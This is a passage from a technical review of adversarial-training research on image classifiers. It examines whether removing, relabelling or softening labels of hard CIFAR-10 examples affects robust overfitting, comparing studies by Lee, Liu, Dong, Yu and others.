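Dong and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, found that results differed between attacks. The full training set often did better than the reduced one under ten-step PGD, but under AutoAttack the two were close or the reduced set was ahead. Removing more of the least stable images narrowed the gap between the attacks, while removing images at random left it about the same. Hard images therefore seem to produce some robustness that appears only under PGD, which may be part of the reason GAIRAT and MART, which emphasise such images, looked so good when they were introduced.

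Removing the hardest examples lowers clean accuracy, so Dong and colleagues advise against using removal as a training method. When they split CIFAR-10 into stable and unstable halves, both class-balanced, ordinary training did better on the unstable half, while adversarial training did far better on the stable half.

Other researchers have removed images mainly to save time. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) reports that selecting examples by loss shortened training and improved robustness on MNIST. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects small training subsets by hardness and extends adversarial training to ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet.

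### Which classes lose their images?

The hardest images are not spread equally across classes. Lee and colleagues place birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs in the hard half of CIFAR-10's classes, and aircraft, cars, horses, ships and trucks in the easy half. Removing the hardest images from the dataset as a whole therefore changes the mix of classes as well as the difficulty.

One experiment removed 5,000 images from TRADES training, either the hardest overall or the hardest 500 from each class, and repeated the comparison with four measures of difficulty. With no images removed, robust accuracy was 54.08%.

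| Measure of difficulty | Hardest overall (%) | Hardest 500 per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors during training | 54.64 | 54.22 |
| Average cross-entropy | 54.45 | 54.01 |
| Distance of the predicted probabilities from the true label | 54.28 | 54.07 |
| Errors of networks trained without the image | 54.25 | 53.97 |

When equal numbers of images are removed from each class, the gain nearly disappears. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes removal less effective because it keeps some of the hardest images and removes easier ones instead. Another possibility is that a network that sees fewer cats may predict "cat" less often and do better on the animals it used to confuse with cats. Overall robust accuracy could then rise while cat images become even more vulnerable to attack.

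Robust accuracy on cats is already low before any examples are removed. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats, although CIFAR-10 has as many images of cats as of cars. With ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy is much smaller, at 98.2% on cars and 88.7% on cats.

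They explain the difference with two classes of points drawn from normal distributions, one more spread out than the other. The spread-out class is harder, and even the best ordinary linear classifier makes more errors on it. An attack moves points from both classes towards each other. With adversarial training, the best classifier's boundary shifts further into the harder class, so clean error rises on that class and falls on the easier one. Removing examples from the harder class could plausibly push the boundary further the same way, but Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by class after removal, so this remains untested.

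Class imbalance doesn't fully explain the difference. Dong and colleagues compared two class-balanced halves, and the stable half still gave far more robustness.

### Giving the hardest images random labels

If hard images help the network become robust, giving them random labels should make it less robust. Lee and colleagues randomly relabeled the 5,000 hardest images at the start of training. In separate runs, they removed the same number of hard images from the start. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, with robust accuracy again measured under Adaptive Auto Attack.

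| The 5,000 hardest images | Standard, clean (%) | Standard, robust (%) | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82 | 46.07 | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 | 82.11 | 46.15 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 48.81 | 84.71 | 48.78 |

Random labels lowered robust accuracy by about half a point or slightly less, and clean accuracy by 4.5 points with standard training and 2.7 with TRADES. So by the end of training, the original labels of these images contributed almost nothing to robustness, though they clearly helped with clean images. Scrambling the labels of the 5,000 *easiest* images made robust accuracy decline steadily, so the network is sensitive to bad labels in general, just not to bad labels on the hardest images.

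Removal does two to three points better than either kind of label. But these figures are from the end of training, and much of the advantage comes from reduced overfitting. At the best checkpoint, removing the same share of images late in training gained only 0.76 points with standard training. Removal also doesn't eliminate overfitting. Its final 48.81% is still three points below the 51.80% from the full training set's best checkpoint, so stopping early helps more than removing a tenth of the data.

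The test also does not show whether the original labels help earlier in training. A network that has just reached its best checkpoint has not yet fitted most of the hard images, and their labels might matter more then.

### Training on the hardest images alone

Liu and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping only one group of images at a time. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, choosing either the easiest, a random selection or the hardest. With the easiest images, robust test accuracy didn't deteriorate during training. With random images, it rose and then fell, as usual. With the hardest, the network did no better under attack than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy.

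Further experiments tested whether the optimiser caused the poor results. Lower learning rates didn't help. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, fitted the hard training images better but didn't raise test accuracy much above chance. Training for 600 epochs didn't change the conclusion, and 20,000-image subsets of SVHN showed the same pattern.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with the WideResNet and gave exact figures. Each row of the table uses one budget for training.

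| Training | Easiest 10,000, clean (%) | Easiest 10,000, robust (%) | Hardest 10,000, clean (%) | Hardest 10,000, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.46 | not reported | 77.60 | not reported |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Under ordinary training, the hard images are nearly as good a training set as the easy ones. But adversarial training on them at 8/255 gives only 8.68% robust accuracy, less than the 10% a network would get by always predicting the same class. Lee and colleagues did not balance these subsets by class. Class mix isn't the main reason for the failure, though, because training also failed on Liu and colleagues' balanced subsets.

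This does not prove that the hardest images do harm in a full training set. A model may learn nothing from them alone and still need them alongside easier images. Two further experiments test more directly whether they do harm.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained on 20,000 images, half of them the hardest and half random, until the learning rate dropped. They then continued training with all 20,000 images, only the random half, or only the hard half. Robust test accuracy fell in both runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run that kept only the random ones. The random-only and hard-only runs used the same number of images, so the size of the set can't explain why their accuracy moved in opposite directions.

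The other experiment, in contrast, supports keeping the hard images. Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in steps until they reached the full CIFAR-10 training set. When they used a validation set to choose the checkpoint, more data gave a better model, even when the added images were the hardest ones left. When they used the final checkpoint instead, more data did not reliably help. They found the same on SVHN and concluded that hard images are still useful if training handles them differently.

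This conflicts with the main result of Lee and colleagues, whose network did better at its best checkpoint without the hardest 10,000 images. Liu and colleagues' smaller sets lacked the hard images from the first epoch, while Lee and colleagues' network had 90 epochs to learn from them, so hard images might help early in training and hurt later. Class balance may matter too, because much of the gain disappeared when Lee and colleagues removed equal numbers from each class. Liu and colleagues balanced their 10,000-image subsets and may have done the same here. The disagreement may also be small. Dong and colleagues also removed images from the start and used the best checkpoint, and their robust accuracy stayed within a point of the full set's for a wide range of sizes. I wouldn't be surprised if a difference that small were positive or negative.

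### Atypical images

A separate line of work removes images because they are unusual for their class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, measure this by asking what happens to an image when it is missing from the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=P\big(h(x)=y \mid x \text{ in training}\big)-P\big(h(x)=y \mid x \text{ left out}\big).$$

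If networks trained with the image always classify it correctly, and networks trained without it do so 70% of the time, the value is 0.3. A high value means the network can't learn the image's label from the rest of the training set. Images with values above 0.15 in ordinary training count as atypical, which covers about 40% of CIFAR-100, and those below 0.02 count as typical.

A ResNet-18 was trained on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. On typical test images, the network trained without atypical images finished with 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy, compared with 85% and 44% for the network trained with all of them. Removing the atypical images, a large part of the data, raised robust accuracy on these test images by eight points, far more than any gain on CIFAR-10.

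The figure leaves out the atypical test images, where removal presumably lowers clean accuracy. When the network trained on the full set, its clean accuracy on those images rose to nearly 40%. Its robust accuracy on them stayed around 10% throughout, however well it fitted the atypical training images, so removal could not lower it much.

Some atypical images look like another class. One CIFAR-100 plate could pass for an apple, and a network that learns to label it a plate may start labeling apples as plates. Consistent with this, the network's representations of different classes moved closer together as atypical images were added to adversarial training. The average cosine distance between them fell from 0.66 with no atypical images to 0.62 with a fifth of them and 0.59 with all of them. In ordinary training, adding atypical images did not hurt performance on typical ones.

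### A study that blames the easy images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, came to the opposite conclusion about overfitting. They noticed that nearly all training images have a small loss when the perturbation budget is small and robust overfitting doesn't occur, whereas many have a large loss when the budget is large. To make the second case resemble the first, they removed the large-loss images from a PreActResNet-18's training data at around epoch 100, but overfitting persisted. It disappeared when they instead removed small-loss images, starting at the beginning of training.

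However, "small-loss" describes an image only at one point in training, and Lee and colleagues' network eventually fitted even the hardest images. Yu and colleagues separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Many images in that group are probably ones that Lee and colleagues would call hard.

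The removal method fits this reading. An image drops out when its loss falls below a limit, and it can return if its loss rises again. This prevents the network from fitting any image, even a hard one, very closely.

It is less clear why removing the large-loss images failed to stop overfitting. Yu and colleagues may have removed too few. Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of CIFAR-10 before overfitting vanished, and Lee and colleagues still saw some overfitting after removing 10%. Yu and colleagues chose images by ranges of loss and do not state how many images each range contained, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation.

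### Why can removal help when clean training hurts?

The 13% experiment and the removal experiments differ in at least five ways, and existing results test only some of them.

| Difference | 13% experiment | Removal experiments | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Network trains on clean versions | Network doesn't train on the images | No |
| Start | First epoch | Epoch 90 or first epoch | Yes, final robust accuracy rises with removal from the first epoch too |
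| Checkpoint | Curves over all epochs | Best or last | Yes, removal can help at both |
| Network | Eight layers | ResNets and WideResNets | Partly, no removal test on a small network |
| Choice of images | Errors of one finished network | Errors or losses over many epochs | Partly, several measures of difficulty work, but no one has tried this one |

The treatment itself is the most likely explanation. Judging by the random-label test, the network seems to learn little about robustness from an attacked hard image, so removing it should do little harm. Training on a clean hard image can do harm, because the network may fit it using features that a small perturbation destroys.

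Two results indirectly suggest that hard images do more harm when they are present and clean than when they are absent. Losch and colleagues got clearly lower robustness when they left the hardest images clean than when they left the easiest clean, whereas Dong and colleagues could remove many of the hardest images with little harm. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different measures of difficulty and different kinds of perturbation.

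*BulletTrain* and MMA leave misclassified images clean but avoid a drastic loss, probably because they leave each image clean only until the network classifies it correctly.

Which images are removed may matter less than it seems. For a related training method, Lee and colleagues measure difficulty by errors on *clean* images. If they ranked images for removal the same way, their hardest 10,000 are those the network most often misclassified without an attack, and probably include many that a fully trained network would misclassify. The ranking does depend on whether the inputs are clean or attacked with PGD. On Liu and colleagues' 0-to-1 difficulty scale, an image's score differed by 0.17 on average between the two, about half the difference expected between two unrelated rankings.

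The role of network size is harder to judge. The eight-layer network still misclassified 13% of its clean training images after training, whereas the WideResNet could fit even the hardest images under attack. If fitting the hardest images causes the harm, a small network should gain less from their removal. That could eliminate the benefit, but it wouldn't explain a drastic drop.

The missing experiment is to train the eight-layer network three times, with the same 6,500 images attacked in one run, left clean in another and removed from the third. If robustness collapses only in the clean run, the two findings are consistent. If it also collapses when the images are removed, that network needed to train on attacked versions of them, and the results from larger networks don't apply to it.

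## Why does fitting high-loss examples lower robustness?

Removing the hardest images can raise robust accuracy, which suggests that fitting them does some harm. The usual explanation is that the network memorises these images late in training. It learns their labels from details that don't carry over to new images, and it becomes less robust elsewhere. The timing supports this explanation. The mathematical models are weaker evidence, because they assume much of what they prove. In two rival accounts, the harm comes from images that the network already handles well, but they may be describing much the same change.

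### The order in which a network fits its images

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 and followed ten groups of images separately. They sorted the images by the difficulty score $d(x)$ described earlier, which is lowest for the hardest images. The groups are

$$\mathcal{G}_i=\{x : 0.1\,i \le d(x) < 0.1\,(i+1)\},\qquad i=0,\dots,9,$$

so $\mathcal{G}_0$ is the hardest tenth and $\mathcal{G}_9$ the easiest. Early in training, the loss fell much faster on $\mathcal{G}_9$ than on the harder groups. Late in training, it fell fastest on $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_3$, and over the same period the robust test error rose. The features in the network's second-to-last layer followed the same order. They were large for easy images first, and those for hard images caught up later. Training for 600 epochs instead of 200 didn't change the order.

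Part of this order follows from how the score is defined, because an image whose loss drops early has a low average loss and can't rank among the hardest. But the score doesn't imply that the network will ever fit $\mathcal{G}_0$, or that the test error will rise when it does.

Changing the network's size or the length of training moved an image's score by 0.02 to 0.04 on average, whereas scores from two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. Ranking images by number of errors instead of average loss gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.95.

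Lee and colleagues, who count errors, saw a sharper change. After the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. Larger perturbation budgets made both the rise and the fall steeper. In ordinary training, clean test accuracy fell only slightly after the cut.

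Timing alone can't show what caused the fall in robustness, because a lower learning rate lets the network fit every image more closely. Its confidence on easy images that it already classifies correctly can change without affecting accuracy. The removal experiments are better evidence of cause because they change which images the network trains on.

### Memorisation or selection?

To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. On those 5,000 images, the network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the other reached 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified a substantial share of them correctly under attack.

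The 0% result is not very surprising. At the end of training, the same kind of network fails under attack on more than half of unseen test images. If training images behave similarly when held out, around 25,000 of the 50,000 would fail. The score would be near 0% if almost all of the ranking's bottom tenth came from those failing images. That should easily be the case, because the ranking selects images that networks keep getting wrong and hardly changes between runs.

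A random set of 5,000 images would probably also show a large gap, with accuracy near 100% when the network trains on them and about 50% when they are held out. The easiest images are therefore an extreme comparison. A better test would choose hard images without using a network's errors, for example by how often people disagree about the label.

Selection doesn't explain the 100% accuracy, though, which shows that the network can eventually fit images it got wrong for much of training. The 0% accuracy shows that it can't predict their labels from the other 45,000 images, so it has memorised them in the usual sense. But the test measures accuracy only on the memorised images, so it can't show that memorising them makes the network less robust on others.

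Lee and colleagues go further and infer that hard images contain no robust features, meaning features that still indicate the right class under attack. If hard images had such features, a network trained on other images should recognise some of them. But a hard image may contain robust features of the wrong class, like the plate that could pass for an apple. A network trained on other images would fail on that plate too, and learning to label it a plate could make the network worse at recognising apples.

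### Hard examples in a linear model

Liu and colleagues also studied a linear classifier, where they could calculate the effect of difficulty. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and the form

$$x = r\,y\,\eta + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed direction of length 1 that separates the two classes. A large $r$ puts the classes far apart and makes the examples easy. The classifier trains on $n$ examples of a single difficulty, and the test set mixes all difficulties. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

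As in a support vector machine, training moves the classifier towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, so only the examples closest to the boundary, which also have the highest loss, determine where it lies. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* treats this as a reason to give such examples more weight. However, these examples improve the boundary if they show clearly how the classes differ, but make it worse if they are mostly noise.

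In this model, harder examples contain more noise relative to the signal, so the classifier learns a direction less closely aligned with $\eta$. If $g(r)$ is the alignment after training on examples of difficulty $r$, with 1 the best possible, the robust test error is

$$\mathcal{R}(r,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,Q\big(r_k\,g(r)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of test examples with difficulty $r_k$, and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Because $g$ grows with $r$, easier training examples always give a lower error.

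For example, suppose all test examples have $r_k=3$, and training on easy examples gives an alignment of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for hard ones.

| $\varepsilon$ | Error after easy examples (%) | Error after hard examples (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 21.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 26.7 |

The gap widens at first, as Liu and colleagues prove, but narrows once the attack defeats both classifiers most of the time. Their proof excludes this case by requiring $r_k\,g(r)>\varepsilon$ for every difficulty in the test set. They say this requirement is met because the classifier can separate the training examples. But with so many dimensions, a classifier can separate them using the noise alone, so the requirement is an extra assumption.

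A bigger limitation is that, in this model, clean training eventually gives the same classifier as adversarial training. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget moves every example the same distance towards the boundary, so the widest-gap direction stays the same and the budget matters only at test time. Real networks, by contrast, can learn from the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training, but hardly at all with adversarial training. The model also doesn't cover what happens when a classifier fits easy examples first and hard ones later, which is the pattern in robust overfitting.

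### The Lipschitz bound

For deep networks, a different argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A small perturbation can't fool a network with a small constant unless the network was already close to changing its answer. Fitting a hard image may require a large constant, because the network has to give that image, and everything within $\varepsilon$ of it, a different label from similar images nearby. *A3T* makes a related argument that attacked misclassified examples require complicated boundaries.

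Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the constant for a two-class network with outputs between −1 and +1. For a network with many parameters, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C .$$

The training set has $n$ examples with $m$ values each, and the network has $b$ parameters. The constants $c$, $W$ and $J$ describe the data and the range of networks allowed. The important quantity is $\gamma$. It rises with $\sigma^2$, the variance of the label for a given input, and with $h$, which measures how much an attack can move the output. It falls with $C$, the mean squared error on the attacked training set.

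Ambiguous images whose label comes out as the less likely class one time in five have a label variance of $4\times0.2\times0.8=0.64$. For clear images, where this happens one time in a hundred, the variance is about 0.04. If we ignore $h$, a training error of 0.1 makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.54 for the ambiguous images. For the clear ones, $\gamma$ is negative and the bound gives no information. As the training error falls, $\gamma$ rises in both cases. The bound is therefore consistent with the idea that fitting ambiguous images very closely is risky.

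However, "hard" now means that the label is unpredictable, whereas the difficulty score measures average loss. The hardest CIFAR-10 images by that score include ambiguous and wrongly labelled ones, but an unusual photograph of a cat can also have a high loss even though its label is certain.

The bound is also very loose. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, it can't exceed roughly 0.03, even if $c$ and the logarithm are only 1. A constant that small would not be a concern. Even a high constant doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the network's output may change quickly only for inputs far from any real image.

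No one can calculate the exact constant for a network the size of ResNet-18, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on it for models trained on different sets of 10,000 images. The estimates are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | $\varepsilon=4/255$ | $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

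At 2/255, the estimate for the hardest images was 12 times that for the easiest, and at 8/255 it was 39 times. The estimates also rose during training, much faster with the hardest images. With $\ell_2$ budgets, the hardest images again gave far higher estimates, but a larger budget didn't reliably raise them.

Since these are upper limits, the true constants could be much smaller and might be ordered differently. A consistent difference of 12 to 39 times still makes it plausible that the outputs of networks trained on hard images change more abruptly. It doesn't show how much of this effect remains when hard images make up a tenth of a full training set.

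### Why the attack makes hard images harder

Lee and colleagues offer a reason why memorisation might do more damage in adversarial training, based on how strongly each example affects the update. In a simple two-class model, the gradient from an example with score $d$ in favour of its true class is proportional to $1/(1+e^d)$. An attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon$.

If a hard example has a score of 1 and an easy one has a score of 4, an attack with $\varepsilon=1$ raises the hard example's gradient from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy one's only from 0.02 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues prove that the attack always widens the gap between the two gradients, as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than the average of the two scores and the model classifies the hard example correctly before the attack.

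That last condition excludes misclassified examples. In the earlier table of three images, the attack raises the gradient for the true-class logit by 0.20 for guarded image A, 0.30 for boundary image B and 0.15 for misclassified image C. Image C already has a large gradient, so the attack can't add much. The theorem therefore explains why boundary images become harder under attack, but it doesn't cover images that networks get wrong from the start.

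In real networks, the prediction error on the 10,000 hardest images rose markedly with the budget used for training, while the error on the 10,000 easiest stayed small. This is consistent with the general idea, but a large gradient shows only that an image strongly influences the update, and that influence could just as well be helpful.

### A model with memorisation features

Lee and colleagues therefore built a second model in which hard examples do reduce robustness. Its inputs contain three kinds of features. Robust features remain useful under attack. Non-robust features help on clean inputs, but the attack can reverse them. A memorisation feature lets the model recognise hard examples it has trained on. The table gives the average value of each feature for an example with label $y$.

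| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples in training | Unseen hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorisation | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

In this model, the scalar $\eta$ is the signal strength, and $\beta\eta<\varepsilon<\eta$. Every feature has Gaussian noise with variance 1, except those set to 0.

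Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the non-robust features no weight. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, the other two weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\mathrm{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}} .$$

Adding hard examples makes the model put less weight on the robust feature and more on the memorisation feature. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy then falls on both normal and hard test examples, while clean accuracy rises on the hard ones. This matches their removal experiments.

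But the proofs require the classifier to have a bias $b$ that isn't zero. Its prediction is the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. For a normal example the memorisation feature is 0, so only $w_{\mathrm{rob}}$ matters, and robust accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\eta-\varepsilon+\frac{b}{w_{\mathrm{rob}}}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\eta-\varepsilon-\frac{b}{w_{\mathrm{rob}}}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $b=0$, the weight disappears from the formula. A smaller weight shrinks the classifier's score but can't change its sign, so adding hard examples has no effect on normal ones at all.

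The model's two classes are mirror images and equally common, so the best bias is zero, and the derivation of the weights leaves it out. Even with a bias, hard examples can have very little effect on robustness. For example, with $\eta=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $b=0.5$, including one hard example for every nine normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.23% to 81.20%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, removing the hardest tenth of the training examples raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points.

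With zero bias, some of the result for hard examples still holds. If $\beta\eta=0.5$, a classifier with any weight on the memorisation feature gets 69% of unseen hard examples right when they are clean, which is above the 50% expected from guessing, and 31% under attack, which is below it. Networks trained only on the hardest CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern. In the model, though, these figures don't depend on how many hard examples the classifier trains on, so the theorem's steady decline no longer occurs.

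The result also depends heavily on the assumption that hard examples have no robust feature. They can't teach the classifier anything about robustness, so the model excludes any benefit from fitting them. The calculation also assumes that the attack can't change a feature that is set to 0. If the attack could shift these features by $\varepsilon$ too, the classifier in this example would give the memorisation feature no weight, because relying on it would make the nine normal examples vulnerable. Real networks can memorise images through much more specific combinations of features, which a linear classifier can't represent.

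### Do guarded images crowd out the rest?

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives almost the opposite explanation of robust overfitting, in which the growing number of guarded images outweighs the few that are still vulnerable. Each guarded image has a smaller gradient than a misclassified one, so at the gradient sizes of images A and C, it would take about three guarded images to balance one misclassified image. Late in training, guarded images could well outnumber the others by more than three to one.

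If this account is right, giving guarded images almost no weight should prevent overfitting. GAIRAT does this, but its accuracy under PGD-20 still fell by about four points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with five for standard training. The account is also hard to reconcile with the removal experiments, in which removing the 10,000 easiest images, most of which should be guarded, lowered robust accuracy by two points. If these images were crowding out the others, removing them should have raised robust accuracy.

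### Are small-loss images to blame?

Yu and colleagues ran removal experiments that suggested small-loss images cause robust overfitting. They then designed a method that keeps those images in training but stops the network from fitting them too closely.

Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) treats an attacked image as small-loss if its loss is below a limit. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 1.5, which corresponds to a true-class probability of 22%, so small-loss images can include some that the network still misclassifies.

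Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising these small losses. Loss scaling multiplies each one by the factor that brings it to 1.5. Weight perturbation temporarily changes the network's parameters to make the small losses larger, calculates the update with the changed parameters, and applies it to the original ones. The table shows averages over five runs with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
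|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Both versions nearly eliminate robust overfitting, but loss scaling also removes much of the robustness. Yu and colleagues accept this because they used loss scaling only to verify the cause of overfitting. It is poor evidence for that cause, since multiplying a loss also multiplies its gradient. Attacked image A, with a loss of 0.357, now has a gradient of 1.26 instead of 0.30, which exceeds the 0.95 for misclassified image C. The method therefore gives easy images more influence on training. A network with 28% robust accuracy also has much less robustness to lose to overfitting.

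Weight perturbation works much better. On a WideResNet-34-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.13% to 54.65% at the best checkpoint and from 46.09% to 54.56% at the last. But most of the benefit may come from perturbing the weights, regardless of which images are chosen. On the smaller network, AWP, which perturbs the weights for every image, reached 49.94% at its best checkpoint and 49.69% at its last. Perturbing them for small-loss images only added 0.8 and 0.6 points. Yu and colleagues don't report a version that perturbs the weights for large-loss images only, which would show whether the choice of images matters.

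Overfitting fell steadily as the limit was raised, but beyond 1.5 robust accuracy also fell, and training sometimes collapsed. Reversing the method to make small losses even smaller didn't stop overfitting and made robustness worse. These results support the idea that fitting images too closely is harmful, but they don't show that the harm comes from images that were easy all along.

### Can the accounts be reconciled?

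Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, combined a remedy from each side, temporal ensembling and the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT, on a ResNet-18. Temporal ensembling is based on the idea that networks memorise large-loss images. It penalises predictions that stray from the network's average prediction over earlier epochs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over five runs.

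| Method | CIFAR-10, best (%) | CIFAR-10, last (%) | SVHN, best (%) | SVHN, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.04 | 42.64 | 45.59 | 39.97 |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.99 | 48.95 | 45.81 | 39.65 |
| MLCAT | 50.43 | 49.96 | 51.60 | 49.20 |
| Both | 50.67 | 50.46 | 51.57 | 49.89 |

Adding temporal ensembling to MLCAT gained at most 0.7 points. The two methods may prevent the same problem, or MLCAT may leave little overfitting for a second method to remove. On SVHN, temporal ensembling didn't help because it starts near the first learning rate cut, when the network has already fitted the training images with high confidence.

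Hameed and Buesser also tracked how closely each network fitted its training images. By the end of standard training, more than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5, which means a true-class probability above 61%. With MLCAT, the share was 20%. With temporal ensembling, it was in between, so this remedy aimed at large-loss images also reduced the number of images with very small losses.

This overlap makes sense if, as suggested earlier, many of the harmful small-loss images are hard ones that the network fitted only after the learning-rate cut. Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to the network becoming too robust for the attack to challenge it on these images, while Lee and colleagues attribute it to the network memorising them. The growing number of guarded images in GAIRAT's account is probably part of the same shift, since a hard image also becomes guarded once the network fits it.

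The accounts still differ on images of medium difficulty, which also reach a small loss late in training. Applying MLCAT's perturbation to the hardest images alone would test the difference, though no one appears to have tried it. This should prevent most of the overfitting if memorising those images causes most of the damage, but not if any image becomes harmful once the network easily resists the attack.

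They also lead to opposite advice about hard images that the network hasn't fitted yet. GAIRAT gives these images more weight so that the network fits them sooner, and its AutoAttack accuracy is well below that of standard training. MLCAT treats them as usual until their loss becomes small, then limits how closely the network fits them. Its AutoAttack accuracy is higher than that of standard training on all three datasets Yu and colleagues tried.

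## How can training use hard examples without memorising them?

Removing the hardest images lowers clean accuracy and gives up anything the network could still learn from them. Other methods keep these images but limit how closely the network fits them, by softening the labels, reducing the images' weight in the loss, or penalising the network when an attack changes its output. On CIFAR-10, softer labels have raised robust accuracy by one to two points under a strong attack, while the benefit of reducing weights is smaller or harder to isolate. With a million generated images in the training set, removing hard examples no longer improves robustness, and few studies have tested the other methods at that scale.

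### Softer labels for harder images

Lee and colleagues propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which makes an image's label less certain the more often the network has got it wrong. They count errors on the clean image until epoch 90 and rescale the counts to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. If $s(x)$ is this score, the target probability for the true class is

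$$\lambda(x)=1-(1-\lambda)\,s(x),$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. The easiest image keeps its ordinary label, and the hardest gets a target of $\lambda$, which Lee and colleagues set separately for each dataset and training method. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, for example, an image halfway up the scale gets a target of 0.8.

The gradient for the true-class logit is now $p_y-\lambda(x)$. For the attacked version of image C, it is −0.95 with an ordinary label and −0.55 with a target of 0.6. With the softer target, the gradient reaches zero once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, so the network still learns from the image, but training doesn't push that probability towards 1.

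Lee and colleagues argue for proportionality by extending their linear model with memorisation features. In the extension, each example has a robust feature of strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and harder examples have a smaller $\alpha$ and a stronger memorisation feature. The ideal classifier relies only on the robust feature, and they prove that the best target for each example is then proportional to its $\alpha$. DPLS gives harder examples lower targets, in line with this result, but it does not use strict proportionality, which would give an example without any robust feature a target of zero. Like the earlier model, the theorem assumes that hard examples teach the network little about robustness.

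The experiments are more persuasive. Lee and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 normally until epoch 90, then applied one of three treatments. Uniform smoothing used the same average target as DPLS, so the two differ only in how they distribute the smoothing. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under Adaptive Auto Attack.

| Treatment | Standard, clean (%) | Standard, robust (%) | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, robust (%) |
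|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 54.64 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 54.02 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

Uniform smoothing barely improved robustness, so the gain from DPLS depends on which images get the softer labels. DPLS also beat removal and uniform smoothing on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where removal lowered robust accuracy, DPLS raised it by 1.5 points with standard training and 0.5 with TRADES. Hard images therefore seem worth keeping even at a small budget.

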